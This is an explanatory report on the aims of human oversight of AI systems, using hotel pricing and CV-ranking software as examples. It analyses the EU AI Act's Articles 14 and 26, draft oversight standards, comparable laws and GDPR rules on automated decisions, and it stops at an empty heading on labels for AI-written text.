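# What Human Oversight of AI Is For: Safety, Business and Technical Aims

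## What human oversight is and which aims it can serve

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system while it is in use and can correct its output, override it or stop it. The person or team with this job is the overseer. Air traffic supervisors oversee software that predicts collisions, senior radiologists oversee software that reads scans, and hotel managers oversee software that sets room prices. The law requires an overseer in some of these settings, while in others the organisation appoints one voluntarily because it wants sensible prices or somebody to answer for mistakes.

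Most definitions of human oversight include both monitoring a system and being able to intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. Definitions differ more over purpose. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity with the goal of mitigating risks. That is reasonable for researchers who want to make dangerous systems safer, but a definition that doesn't specify a purpose is more useful for finding out what overseers are for in practice. Under the risk-based definition, a manager who watches a pricing system purely to protect revenue would count as an overseer only if "risk" were stretched to include lost revenue.

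### Providers, deployers and classes of risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. A provider develops and supplies an AI system, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. For example, a software company that sells a CV-ranking tool is a provider, and a bank that uses the tool to rank job applicants is a deployer. Overseers often work for the deployer, but what they can see and control depends a good deal on what the provider built.

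The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page sets out four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk uses, limited-risk uses, and uses with minimal or no risk. The Act places strict requirements on high-risk systems because they can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's examples include software that scores exams, rates borrowers or sorts CVs. The requirements apply to recruitment tools only from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline of October 2026.

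A low-risk system is any system outside the high-risk class that the Act does not otherwise restrict, such as one that sets hotel room prices. The Commission says that most AI systems pose limited to no risk. "Low-risk" refers only to the danger to individuals, not the company. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how operations managers oversee AI, notes that a low-risk system can still cause its owner economic damage when it malfunctions.

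### A revenue manager and a recruiter

The first example is a hotel chain that uses software to price its rooms while a revenue manager watches the results. According to Salgado-Criado, such software may make a pricing decision every day for each hotel, room type, rate type and future date. For a chain with 50 hotels, four room types, five rates and a one-year booking window, the software would set 365,000 prices a day. No one can read them all, so the manager follows summary measures: revenue per available room (room income divided by the number of rooms on offer, sold or unsold), occupancy, customer satisfaction and the hotel's online reputation. The manager looks at an individual price only when something flags it as an exception.

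In practice, managers have some influence over such systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2015 pilot by Chen and colleagues at five budget hotels in Shanghai. The hotel company had found the usual optimisation methods impractical, partly because hotel managers will not act on a room allocation they cannot explain. The designers therefore kept the number of possible situations and actions small enough to print the system's whole policy as a table that managers could read.

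The second example is a recruiter who reviews CVs after software has ranked them. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's development and compliance teams, and their paper *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* divides the process into five stages. First, the software extracts structured facts from each CV's free-form text. Second, it converts those facts and the job description into lists of numbers. Third, it scores each applicant, often by cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction; some systems use a large language model's recommendation instead. Fourth, it ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist. Fifth, the recruiter makes the final decision.

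The software can make mistakes at any stage. Parsing is still hard because people lay out their CVs in so many ways. If the parser misreads a two-column CV, the software may rank the applicant 140th, and a recruiter who reads only the top twenty won't discover the error.

### Gates and switches

People loosely call the recruiter a "human in the loop" and the revenue manager a "human on the loop" or "over the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace these spatial terms with the causal question of whether the process would still produce its output if the person did nothing.

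If the output would not appear without the person, the person's involvement is constitutive, and he or she is a human in the loop. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate, because each decision takes effect only after the human contributes, even if the contribution is a routine signature. If the output would appear anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the involvement is corrective. This person is a human over the loop, who watches the whole process and steps in when it goes wrong, and works like a switch. Moving a system one level along a well-known scale of automation can turn the human from a gate into a switch, as when a computer that acted only once a human approved now acts unless a human vetoes within a minute.

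The classification applies to individual decisions, so one job can include both roles. If the hotel's prices go live at midnight unless the revenue manager blocks them, the manager is over the loop. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026), a technical paper on hotel-style pricing, recommends that revenue managers review prices before they take effect, especially large changes. A chain that required this review for large changes would put its manager in the loop for those changes and could leave the manager over the loop for the rest. The recruiter is in the loop for invitations, because no applicant gets an interview unless the recruiter chooses them. For applicants below the cut-off, the ranking takes effect by default, and the recruiter can correct it only by scrolling down.

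The timing of oversight also matters. A revenue manager can block a price before any guest sees it, review last week's prices and adjust the settings, or set a floor and a ceiling in advance. Baum and Laux count all three as corrective, but only blocking a price changes that particular decision.

Baum and Laux argue that oversight proper is always corrective. In their view, an overseer must be prepared and positioned to monitor the process and intervene in it, whereas someone who has to approve each output is part of the process. Salgado-Criado reaches much the same view from control theory, the engineering study of feedback. In this account, oversight is control of the control system, as when a quality committee checks a factory's output, and a person involved in every decision is part of the system that needs checking.

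Other writers take a broader view. At the 2025 seminar that Langer, Dachselt and colleagues document in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed human approval of outputs among the kinds of involvement that serve oversight's objectives. This differs less from Baum and Laux's position than it may seem, because they accept that one person may both take part in a decision and oversee the system. A recruiter who picks interviewees from a shortlist is taking part in the decision, and is also overseeing the software if they notice that the ranking keeps pushing older applicants down and can do something about it. Baum and Laux worry that people who run a process lose some of the distance they need to judge it, so they suggest adding a second, independent overseer who can see patterns across many decisions.

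Either arrangement can fail to provide real oversight. Reviewers may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Review may also be nominal, meaning that a person formally approves outputs but does not examine them or cannot change them. For example, someone who is required to click "approve" is a human in the loop, but their review protects nobody if they click it 300 times an hour.

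### Four aims and a test for telling them apart

Lauber-Rönsberg lists the objectives of human oversight as risk mitigation, trustworthy systems, human agency and autonomy, human-centred AI, and accountability. Salgado-Criado adds technical and business goals. Some of these aims, such as autonomy, are hard to turn into instructions for an employee, but four are easier.

The safety aim is to prevent harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) quotes this wording from Article 14 of the AI Act. The technical aim is to keep a system accurate, stable and working as specified. The business aim is to protect or raise revenue, lower costs, or protect the organisation's reputation and legal position. The accountability aim is to ensure that an identifiable person answers for what the system does.

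You can identify which aim an overseer serves by whose loss the organisation tells them to prevent and which measure they watch. The measures below are examples; a real employer or hotel might choose others.

| Aim | Whose loss | Measure at the hotel | Measure in recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | People whom the output affects | Price differences between groups of guests | Differences in shortlisting rates between groups of applicants |
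| Technical | Whoever relies on the output being right | Gap between forecast and actual bookings | Share of CVs that the parser misreads |
| Business | The organisation | Revenue per available room, occupancy | Time and cost to fill a post |
| Accountability | Anyone entitled to an answer later | Share of large price changes with a named approver | Share of rejections with a named decision-maker and a reason |

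Both halves of the test are necessary, because a measure on its own can mislead. A hotel may track complaints because unhappy guests do not come back, or because complaints are the first sign that the software charges some groups more than others. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, software scores applicants on recorded video interviews, and a hiring manager checks the rate of errors in the transcripts. Although the error rate seems to be a technical measure, the manager's instructions are to catch applicants whom the software cannot score adequately. Transcripts are less accurate when the audio is poor, and less accurate still when the applicant's first language is not English. The loss that the check is meant to prevent is largely the applicant's, so its aim is at least partly safety.

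Stated intentions can mislead too. An employer may say that its recruiters protect applicants' rights while their screens show only how long each job has been vacant. In that case, what the screens show is better evidence of the oversight's aim, because overseers can hardly correct problems they cannot see.

Accountability aims can be hard to tell apart from business aims. If every price change has a named approver, a guest, a regulator or the board can find someone who must explain it. But the company can also blame that person, and the EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for what the system decides. Oversight meant to limit the organisation's own legal exposure serves a business aim, whatever it is called.

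Oversight can also serve more than one aim at once. Gaube and colleagues allow for oversight that puts safety first and efficiency second, while Salgado-Criado reports that efficiency comes first for many low-risk systems, with safety second.

### The same override, for four different reasons

An overseer's action rarely reveals its aim. Suppose a storm closes an airport, bookings surge, and the pricing software triples the rate for the last rooms in the nearest hotel. The revenue manager overrides it and restores the normal price. The manager may want to keep stranded families from spending the night on the terminal floor (safety), or may be correcting an error because the software has mistaken the emergency for a trade fair and its forecasts for the week are now worthless (technical). The manager may also want to avoid screenshots of the price on social media (business), or may be following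 a rule that no price can double unless a named manager has approved it (accountability). In all four cases, the log shows the same old price, new price, time and user.

A recruiter who moves the applicant ranked 140th onto the shortlist could likewise have several reasons. The recruiter may suspect that the software penalises a career break for childcare, may have spotted the parsing error, may want to hire a strong candidate before a competitor does, or may have to sign off on the list and be unwilling to defend it as it stands. A count of overrides therefore shows that somebody intervened, but not on whose behalf.

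### Purpose, motive and effect

People discussing oversight often confuse three questions: what purpose a rule states for it, why an organisation sets it up, and what it achieves. Legal texts can establish the stated purpose. Interviews, job descriptions and budgets can reveal an organisation's motives, but only experiments and records of outcomes can show the effects. An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the other two.

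Recruitment software shows how easily accounts of what oversight is for can differ. Punzi and colleagues explain that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems exist to protect people's health and fundamental rights. When they describe the screening process, they write that final decisions stay with human professionals to ensure accountability and regulatory compliance. These statements can both be true, but we can't tell from either whether recruiters catch unfair rankings. The EDPS treats that as a separate question, calling oversight effective only where it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

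Oversight that a firm carries out for commercial reasons can also protect outsiders. The AI Act does not require anyone to watch the hotel chain's prices, and the chain employs a revenue manager to make money. Yet a manager who cancels the storm-night price to protect the brand also spares the stranded travellers. Economists would say that the manager has prevented an external harm, a loss that falls on people outside the organisation that runs the system. This protection lasts only while the outsiders' interests coincide with the firm's. At the hotel, that ends when a price that poorer guests cannot afford still fills the rooms.

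## What laws and standards say oversight is for

The bank that ranks CVs is in a similar position to the hotel, because it seldom learns that it has overlooked a good applicant. Neither firm has much commercial reason to prevent these losses to outsiders. A legal duty can supply one, depending on what it requires overseers to prevent and what powers it gives them.

According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, but their rules are less specific than the EU's. The EU's AI Act states an aim for oversight and lists abilities that overseers need.

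### The aim in Article 14

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as the bank's CV-ranking software. Its first paragraph, as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to build these systems, including their screens and controls, so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) while in use. The article does not define "effectively". Because the requirement concerns design, software can meet it on the day of sale even if the buyer later assigns oversight to someone who has no time for it.

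Under Article 14(2), the aim of human oversight is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". This includes risks from using the system as its provider intended and from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If a recruiter ranks applicants for management jobs with software built for warehouse jobs, that is probably foreseeable misuse.

The paragraph adds that oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The overseer is therefore a backstop. The provider should already have tested the parser and checked the data for bias, and the recruiter deals with any problems that remain.

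Under this wording, the overseer must prevent losses to the applicant, not to the bank. The aims do not include revenue, costs or the deployer's reputation. They also leave out accountability and human autonomy, which Anne Lauber-Rönsberg counts among the objectives of oversight. But Article 14 does not specify what the overseer should measure. For instance, it does not require the recruiter's screen to show the shortlisting rates of men and women.

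### Who chooses the measures

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. When technically feasible, the provider builds some measures into the product before sale, such as a warning that the parser could read only half of a CV. The provider identifies other measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of a sample of rejected CVs. Either kind alone may be enough.

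The provider thus decides much of what oversight involves, although it never meets the applicants and is paid by the bank. It may not fully understand its own product either. Punzi and colleagues examine recruitment software that relies on another company's general-purpose AI model. The seller is responsible for legal compliance but may struggle to get the technical information needed to demonstrate it. The bank then lacks this information too and may be unable to maintain meaningful oversight, which would harm the applicants. Punzi and colleagues attribute the use of outside models partly to market and financial pressure to adopt the latest technology. If they are right, commercial choices can weaken safety oversight before any overseer starts work.

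### The five abilities

Article 14(4) lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Applied to a recruiter at the bank, the list might mean the following:

- Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The recruiter should know that the parser has trouble with two-column CVs.
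- Remain aware of automation bias. The article singles out systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers, which is what a ranked list of applicants does.
- Interpret the output correctly. A cosine similarity of 0.83 measures how closely a CV resembles a job description. It doesn't mean that the applicant has an 83% chance of doing the job well.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The recruiter can ignore the ranking and read every CV, or move the applicant ranked 140th onto the shortlist.
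- Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. In recruitment, a safe state might be one in which no rejection emails go out until someone has checked the ranking.

A provider can install a stop button, but it can only encourage overseers to recognise their own automation bias and understand the system's limitations. Langer and colleagues point out that there is no clear standard for when overseers do either well enough. The paragraph also sets no target for results. Its wording allows for a recruiter who has all five abilities and never corrects anything, whether because the ranking was faultless or because the recruiter wasn't paying attention.

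The technical aim is reflected in the overseer's ability to monitor for anomalies and malfunctions, which are failures to work as specified. Article 14 treats this monitoring as a means to safety, but it does not catch every risk. If the bank's software scores applicants by years of continuous employment, as its designers intended, it gives lower scores to people who took time off to care for children. An overseer who watches only for technical faults would miss this harm, because the software is not malfunctioning. Article 14(2) still covers the harm because it includes risks from using a system as intended.

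### Two people for each match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means picking people out at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. A football stadium that uses it to find banned fans may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is a gate because the match has no consequences until the humans contribute, while the abilities to override and stop a system are switches.

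The reason for the rule is in *Recital 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which refers to the significant consequences that an incorrect match can have for the person concerned. The concern is again harm to an outsider. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals create no duties of their own.

Under the recital, the requirement should also not cause unnecessary burden or delay. Both verifiers may belong to the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. It can be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Two stewards at one desk could therefore comply. The protection depends on whether the second steward checks the fan's face or relies on the first steward's answer, and the log might look the same in either case.

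EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-verifier rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. A false match may harm a person more in those settings than anywhere else. Police still face other limits. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, for example, they may not rely solely on a match in recorded footage to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone.

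### What the deployer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". These people exercise the abilities described in Article 14. The deployer must also use the system according to the provider's instructions and monitor how it works.

These words exclude some kinds of nominal review. A junior recruiter who is not allowed to change the ranking lacks authority, and so cannot be the bank's overseer. It is harder to exclude a recruiter who has 20 seconds for each CV. That recruiter arguably lacks support, but Article 26 sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. Deployers also remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the measures the provider has indicated, so the bank can assign oversight to the same person who has to fill the post by Friday. The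 article does not bar the overseer from pursuing business aims, and it contains no general rule on which aim comes first.

It does rank them in one situation. If the bank has reason to think that the software may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty applies however many vacancies are open, and a fall in the bank's revenue does not trigger it.

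Financial institutions whose internal governance is regulated by EU financial services law fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those rules, which exist largely to keep such institutions soundly run. The wording does not limit this to financial uses such as credit scoring, so on its face it also covers a bank's recruitment software. A bank could then meet a duty meant to protect job applicants through procedures designed mainly to manage its own risks.

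Article 14 leaves out accountability, but the deployer's duties in Article 26 address it. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them. These duties give people a starting point for asking who decided and why, though Article 26 does not require a named decision-maker for each rejection.

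### The Act's wider purposes

Recital 73 describes oversight a little more broadly than Article 14 does. Overseers should ensure that people use the system as intended and address its impacts throughout its life. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and it should respond to its human operator. It should also help overseers judge when and how to step in to prevent harm, and whether to halt a system that "does not perform as intended". The second ground is technical and, read alone, would justify stopping a system that is inaccurate but harms nobody. However, a recital cannot widen the aim in Article 14(2).

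The Act as a whole also has economic purposes. The European Commission's *Article 1* page lists a better-functioning internal market, wider use of trustworthy AI and support for innovation, alongside strong protection for health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment. According to Punzi and colleagues, the Act's main legal basis is the EU treaty article on the internal market, supplemented by an article on data protection.

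The market aims in Article 1 differ from a firm's business aim. Common rules let a company sell the same CV software in every member state. Buyers may also trust a product more if they know they can stop it, so oversight might help AI spread. But that benefit goes to the European economy, and Article 1 does not task the overseer with raising the bank's profits or the hotel's occupancy. Citing Article 1 to argue that Article 14 also protects revenue confuses the purpose of the whole law with the purpose of one duty in it.

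The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, separates safety from performance even more clearly. It redefines "safety component", a term that helps determine which systems in regulated products are high-risk. A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The recitals exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience.

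In a hotel lift, software that keeps the doors from closing on a guest has a safety function, but a scheduling program that groups guests to shorten their wait does not. The scheduling program could still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone. The Omnibus uses this distinction to classify systems, not to instruct overseers, but if the scheduling program is not high-risk, Article 14 does not apply to the work of the people who watch it.

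### What the Act asks of low-risk systems

The hotel chain's pricing software is a low-risk system, so neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to it. The chain may let the software run unsupervised, or it may employ a revenue manager and decide what the manager should protect.

The chain does have one duty, under Article 4, which applies to providers and deployers of any AI system. Until July 2026 they had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among the staff who operate or use the system. The Omnibus now requires only that they take measures to support that literacy, and expressly does not require them to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, interprets this as a duty to document training and awareness programmes, but not to certify each person's competence. A half-day course for the revenue manager might be enough. The course need not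 cover how to override prices, and the manager need not have the power to do so.

Beyond that, the Act relies on encouragement. *Article 95*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to encourage codes of conduct through which organisations voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to other systems. Those requirements include Article 14. Individual companies or industry bodies may write the codes, with or without outsiders such as civil society groups.

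If the hotel chain adopted Article 14 in this way, it would take on an aim as well as a procedure. Its revenue manager would have to look for risks to guests' rights, such as prices that differ by nationality, and not only watch revenue per available room. The chain could soften this considerably, since *Recital 165*, on Mishcon de Reya's site, allows codes to adapt the requirements to a system's purpose and lower risk. The recital also justifies codes on the grounds that they may lead to "a larger uptake of ethical and trustworthy AI", which is closer to the market aims of Article 1 than to the safety aim of Article 14.

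Article 95 also provides for voluntary codes that cover AI systems of every risk class. These codes should set clear objectives, with indicators that measure whether organisations meet them. Example objectives include environmental sustainability, AI literacy, inclusive design and the prevention of harm to vulnerable people. Article 14, which is mandatory, does not call for such measurement. But firms can decline to sign the codes. Punzi and colleagues argue that earlier voluntary principles for AI had limited practical effect because they left companies and public bodies so much discretion.

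### When the duties begin

No one yet has to comply with Article 14. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

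Even after the new dates, the Act exempts many existing systems. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model rather than each copy, so a bank could buy CV software in 2029 and have no duty under the Act to oversee its use on applicants, provided that the seller first marketed that model before December 2027 and has not significantly redesigned it since. How long the exemption lasts depends on which changes count as significant, and replacing the language model that scores applicants might well count. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

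Some products may never come fully under Article 14. The Omnibus moves AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery rules, and the Commission must add matching safety requirements to those rules. It also lets the Commission limit how far Article 14 and several neighbouring articles apply to other regulated products where sectoral law protects people at least as well.

Because of the delay, studies of current practice can show what firms do without compulsion from Article 14, but not whether Article 14 works. A bank whose recruiters check rankings in 2026 may do so because it wants better hires, fears a lawsuit or is complying with another law, such as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts fully automated decisions. It may also be preparing to comply with Article 14. The European Commission runs a voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, that invites companies to comply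 with the Act's key obligations, and Lewis Silkin advises its readers not to treat the new deadlines as a reason to delay.

### What the draft standards add

The missing standards matter because Article 14 is so general. When the EU formally accepts a European standard for this purpose, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standard for Article 14 is still a draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published it on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. DIN's British counterpart, BSI, says in *AI trustworthiness framework* that the draft covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight in any sector, primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

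DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) turns Article 14 into tasks, as its contents list shows. The clause on objectives takes up less than a page. Risk management comes next, starting with identifying risk scenarios and the time available to react. This order fits Article 14(2), since an organisation has to know what could go wrong before it can decide what an overseer should watch. Other headings cover overload and conflict, and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time.

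The draft has three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A recruitment team could use all three by comparing last month's shortlists with the applications, responding to a warning that the parser has failed, and watching a live display of shortlisting rates. None of the category names refers to approving each output before it takes effect, which resembles Baum and Laux's view that oversight proper is corrective. Biometric identification is again the exception. The draft has one clause on technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and another on keeping reviewers independent of each other. The independence clause could stop one steward from copying the other.

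A separate part covers the measures that providers leave to deployers, with a heading on "limitations on residual risk". The heading suggests that this part is meant to stop providers from selling a dangerous product and relying on the buyer's staff to make it safe. Each power of intervention also has its own clause: disregard, override, reverse and transition to a safe state.

The clause on automation bias may be the most demanding. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but the draft puts awareness and testing under separate headings. Langer and colleagues explain why the difference matters. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that someone has told the recruiter about automation bias and that a stop button exists. An empirical test would measure whether recruiters monitoring the software for a set period notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and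 correct them accurately. A checklist is easy to use, but an auditor relying on one may certify oversight that doesn't work. Tests require specialists in human behaviour, may not carry over from one workplace to another, and may need to be repeated after every software update or change of staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that tests need a right answer to compare with, which is hard to find for fairness because its definitions cannot all be satisfied at once. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards as the best possible. The uncertainty would also burden small firms without a compliance department. The draft's testing clause would help prevent inadequate arrangements from passing if it sets a demanding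 enough test, but it might add to the burden on small firms.

ISO/IEC is also preparing an international standard, 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). It became a draft international standard in November 2025, and DIN's public enquiry on it ran until 16 February 2026. According to its scope statement, it offers guidance on human control and monitoring to all types of organisation, throughout an AI system's life cycle. This scope is broader than Article 14's, since the statement does not restrict the guidance to high-risk systems or tie it to health, safety or fundamental rights. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the choice of aim to the organisation, so a hotel chain could use it to organise oversight that protects its revenue.

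### Other laws and codes

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, which manage workers largely through software. Its stated purpose is to improve working conditions and the protection of personal data in platform work. Platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers at least every two years, and the people overseeing those decisions must have the authority to override them. Only a human may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. The directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

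The directive also protects overseers from dismissal and other penalties for doing their job. Article 26 of the AI Act has no equivalent protection. This matters when safety and business aims conflict, because employees who fear for their jobs may hesitate to use their authority when doing so would cost their employer money.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI. It aims to accelerate that use while requiring safeguards for "high-impact" systems, which are those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability for these systems, with a fail-safe where practicable. An agency can waive a safeguard, including human oversight, if it would unacceptably impede critical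 operations.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires human management and supervision of high-impact AI as one of several measures for safety and reliability. The law as a whole aims to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which binds only the states that ratify it, aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires "adequate" oversight suited to the context and risks, and leaves the details to each state.

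Companies also write such rules for their own models. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task.

Several of these texts include economic goals, but as purposes of the law or policy as a whole. None of the binding texts gives overseers the task of protecting the deployer's revenue.

| Instrument | Systems covered | Stated aim | Required powers |
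|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 and Article 26 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Monitor, disregard, override, reverse and stop; two people confirm remote biometric matches |
| AI Act, Article 95 | Other systems, voluntarily | Wider uptake of trustworthy AI | Only those that a code adopts |
| Draft prEN 18229-3 (DIN) | AI systems in any sector | Support compliance with the AI Act | Disregard, override, reverse, bring to a safe state |
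| Draft 42105 (ISO/IEC) | AI systems in any organisation | Guidance on human control and monitoring | None, as it is guidance |
| Platform Work Directive | Software that monitors or manages platform workers | Better working conditions and data protection | Override; a human decides on suspension and termination |
| M-25-21 | High-impact AI in US federal agencies | Faster adoption, with public trust | Suitable intervention; a fail-safe where practicable |
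| AI Basic Act, South Korea | High-impact AI | Rights and dignity, quality of life, competitiveness | Human management and supervision |
| Council of Europe convention | Mainly AI used by or for public authorities | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Left to each state |

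## When a human's involvement decides which rules apply

The law can give an organisation a commercial reason to appoint a human overseer, although no binding text requires overseers to protect revenue. Some rules apply only when software decides without a person, and others are less strict once a person has reviewed the output. An organisation that involves a person may therefore avoid a ban, a labelling requirement, a product clearance or an audit. This serves a business aim, even if the rule exists to protect people outside the organisation.

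The benefit to outsiders in return for the exemption depends on what the person must do to satisfy the rule. Suppose the bank receives 3,000 applications. If a click is enough, a recruiter who spends ten seconds on each CV can secure the exemption in just over eight hours. If the recruiter has to consider each application properly, and this takes five minutes, the same exemption requires 250 hours of work. A bank that wants only the exemption will choose the quickest review that qualifies.

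### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

As the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them significantly. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

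Job rejections are significant enough, since the GDPR's recitals give e-recruiting without human intervention as an example. The hotel's prices usually aren't decisions about an individual, because every guest sees the same ones. That could change if the software used each guest's personal data to set prices. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities gave prices so high that they effectively bar someone from a service as an example of a significant effect.

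Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an employer might try to avoid it by having a recruiter confirm each rejection. The 2018 guidelines rule out the crudest version of this, in which the organisation fabricates human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and someone who routinely applies the software's result without any actual influence on it does not count. The Amsterdam court of appeal took a similar approach to Uber's treatment of its drivers in 2023.

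A subtler way to avoid the rules was to split the work between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. Under this arrangement, SCHUFA could say it had made no decision, and the bank could say its own employee had made it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered the arrangement in a case brought by a person who had been refused a loan. SCHUFA had explained its scoring only in outline and kept secret how much weight it gave each factor.

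The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, treats the calculation of a credit score as an automated decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the reasoning quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, companies could circumvent Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory act. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

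The judgment shifts attention from who signs a refusal to what determines it. If a CV-ranking company scored the bank's job applicants itself, and the bank rejected nearly everyone with a low score, the same reasoning could make the score a decision. This is an inference, because the CJEU ruled only on credit scores.

A lender can still stay outside Article 22 by giving other evidence real weight, but the judgment does not specify how much is enough. Verfassungsblog notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". This is useful evidence but isn't conclusive on its own, because a loan officer who studies every file and agrees with an accurate score 97% of the time produces the same figures as one who never opens a file. To tell them apart, a court would need to know what each officer read, how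 long it took and what happened when they disagreed with the score.

### The British test of meaningful involvement

The UK has written into statute a test of whether human involvement in a decision is meaningful, while relaxing the restriction on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, with effect from February 2026. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

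The tight restriction in Article 22B now applies mainly to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For most other data, a company may let software decide alone if it follows the safeguards in Article 22C. The company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The business value of a human reviewer therefore varies with the data. A British bank that ranks CVs without sensitive data avoids the Article 22C safeguards if it involves a recruiter meaningfully. If its software used health data, the recruiter's involvement would spare it a near-ban. In both cases, an applicant whom a recruiter rejects after a short but meaningful review has no right under these articles to a second look, whereas one rejected by software alone does.

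Article 22D lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power either to rule out 20-second reviews or to accept them.

### Labels on AI-written text

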